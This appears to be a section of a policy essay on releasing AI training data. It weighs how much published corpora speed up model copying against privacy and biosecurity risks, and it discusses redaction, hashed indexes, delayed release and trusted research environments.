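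A published dataset saves other developers work, including any who would take fewer precautions. Cottier tried to estimate how much work by looking at GPT-NeoX-20B, a model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2022 as part of an effort to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI had not published GPT-3's data or training code. Cottier's best guess was that the lack of large enough datasets, and of code to process raw data, delayed EleutherAI by four weeks. He was 90% confident that the delay was between one and ten weeks. He thought the lack of training code caused a longer delay, of about two months.

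These are one analyst's judgements, not measurements. Cottier estimated four weeks mainly because removing duplicates alone took EleutherAI several days, and he inferred that the whole job took at least ten times as long. EleutherAI built its dataset, The Pile, without funding, which suggests that a lack of data was never a great obstacle. It then published The Pile, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B, which Cottier thought might have saved Meta more than a week.

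A new web corpus would probably save less work today for someone trying to copy a model, because anyone can already download the data for Olmo 3 or K2-Horizon. The data behind a leading closed model would help more, especially if they showed how the developer chose and mixed its sources. But training a comparable model would still take a great deal of computing power, which few organisations have.

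It is also debatable whether copying belongs in a safety case. If a rival uses the data to build an equally careful model, the loss is commercial. Copying becomes a safety problem if the rival is reckless, or if faster copying pushes every developer to hurry. Cottier's estimate covers only the time saved, so it can't show whether any of this happened.

### Sharing data with less risk

Supporters of openness reply that outsiders also find faults and get them fixed. For example, six datasets added hashes, and LAION produced a cleaned dataset. But fixes don't reach the copies that people have already downloaded or the models they have trained. A developer who expects to find serious problems should therefore look for them before publishing. Developers can also let outsiders do much of this work without giving everyone the whole corpus.

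Developers can redact personal details, as the makers of BLOOM's search tool do, but redaction software makes many mistakes. The program that blurred faces in CommonPool missed many of them. Elazar and colleagues searched image captions for phone numbers, but most of the strings they found were something else, so automatic redaction would have removed them unnecessarily.

If a developer trains a model on the original text and redacts personal details only in the published version, outsiders can't use that version to find out whether the model memorised someone's number. Redacting before training avoids this problem and also gives the model fewer details to leak.

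A hashed index reveals less because the developer publishes a hash of each document instead of its text. Nobody can read a document from its hash, but a novelist can hash her own book and look for a match. She would find only exact copies, though hashing shorter passages would catch more.

Hashes are a poor way to protect short personal details. An ordinary computer can compute a million hashes a second, so someone could try all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in under three hours and recover every number in the index. A developer who wants to let people look up phone numbers would do better to run a search service that limits how many queries each person can make.

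Hashes can also help inspectors detect tampering. If a developer publishes one hash of the entire corpus when it releases a model, inspectors can check whether the corpus it later shows them is the same. Carlini and colleagues propose a public record of this kind so that everyone who downloads a dataset can be sure of getting the same one. Such a record would not prove that the developer trained the model on that corpus.

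Delay is the simplest way to reduce copying. Cottier was 90% confident that publishing training code a year or more late would speed up the leading developers by no more than a month. The same might be true of data, although a good method for choosing web pages could stay valuable for longer than the model it was first used for. Delay does not protect privacy, and researchers would get the data only after most users had moved on to newer models.

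Bloomfield and colleagues favour trusted research environments for the most dangerous biological data. Approved researchers send their code to a secure system that holds the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England. Training large AI models in such a system is mostly untried and might need special computing clusters. For the most hazardous data, the trained model's parameters would also have to stay inside the system.

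Someone also has to decide who is a legitimate researcher. *BioTIER* (2026) recommends removing the most dangerous biological content from pretraining data and giving verified scientists access to some of the rest. It notes that neighbouring fields have systems for checking scientists' affiliations, but that nobody has systematically deployed them for AI and biology.

Restrictions can also do harm. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues would have worked in early 2020, when scientists everywhere needed data on a new virus. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This exception is sensible, but in the first weeks, when sharing data may help most, officials may not yet know that an outbreak is significant.
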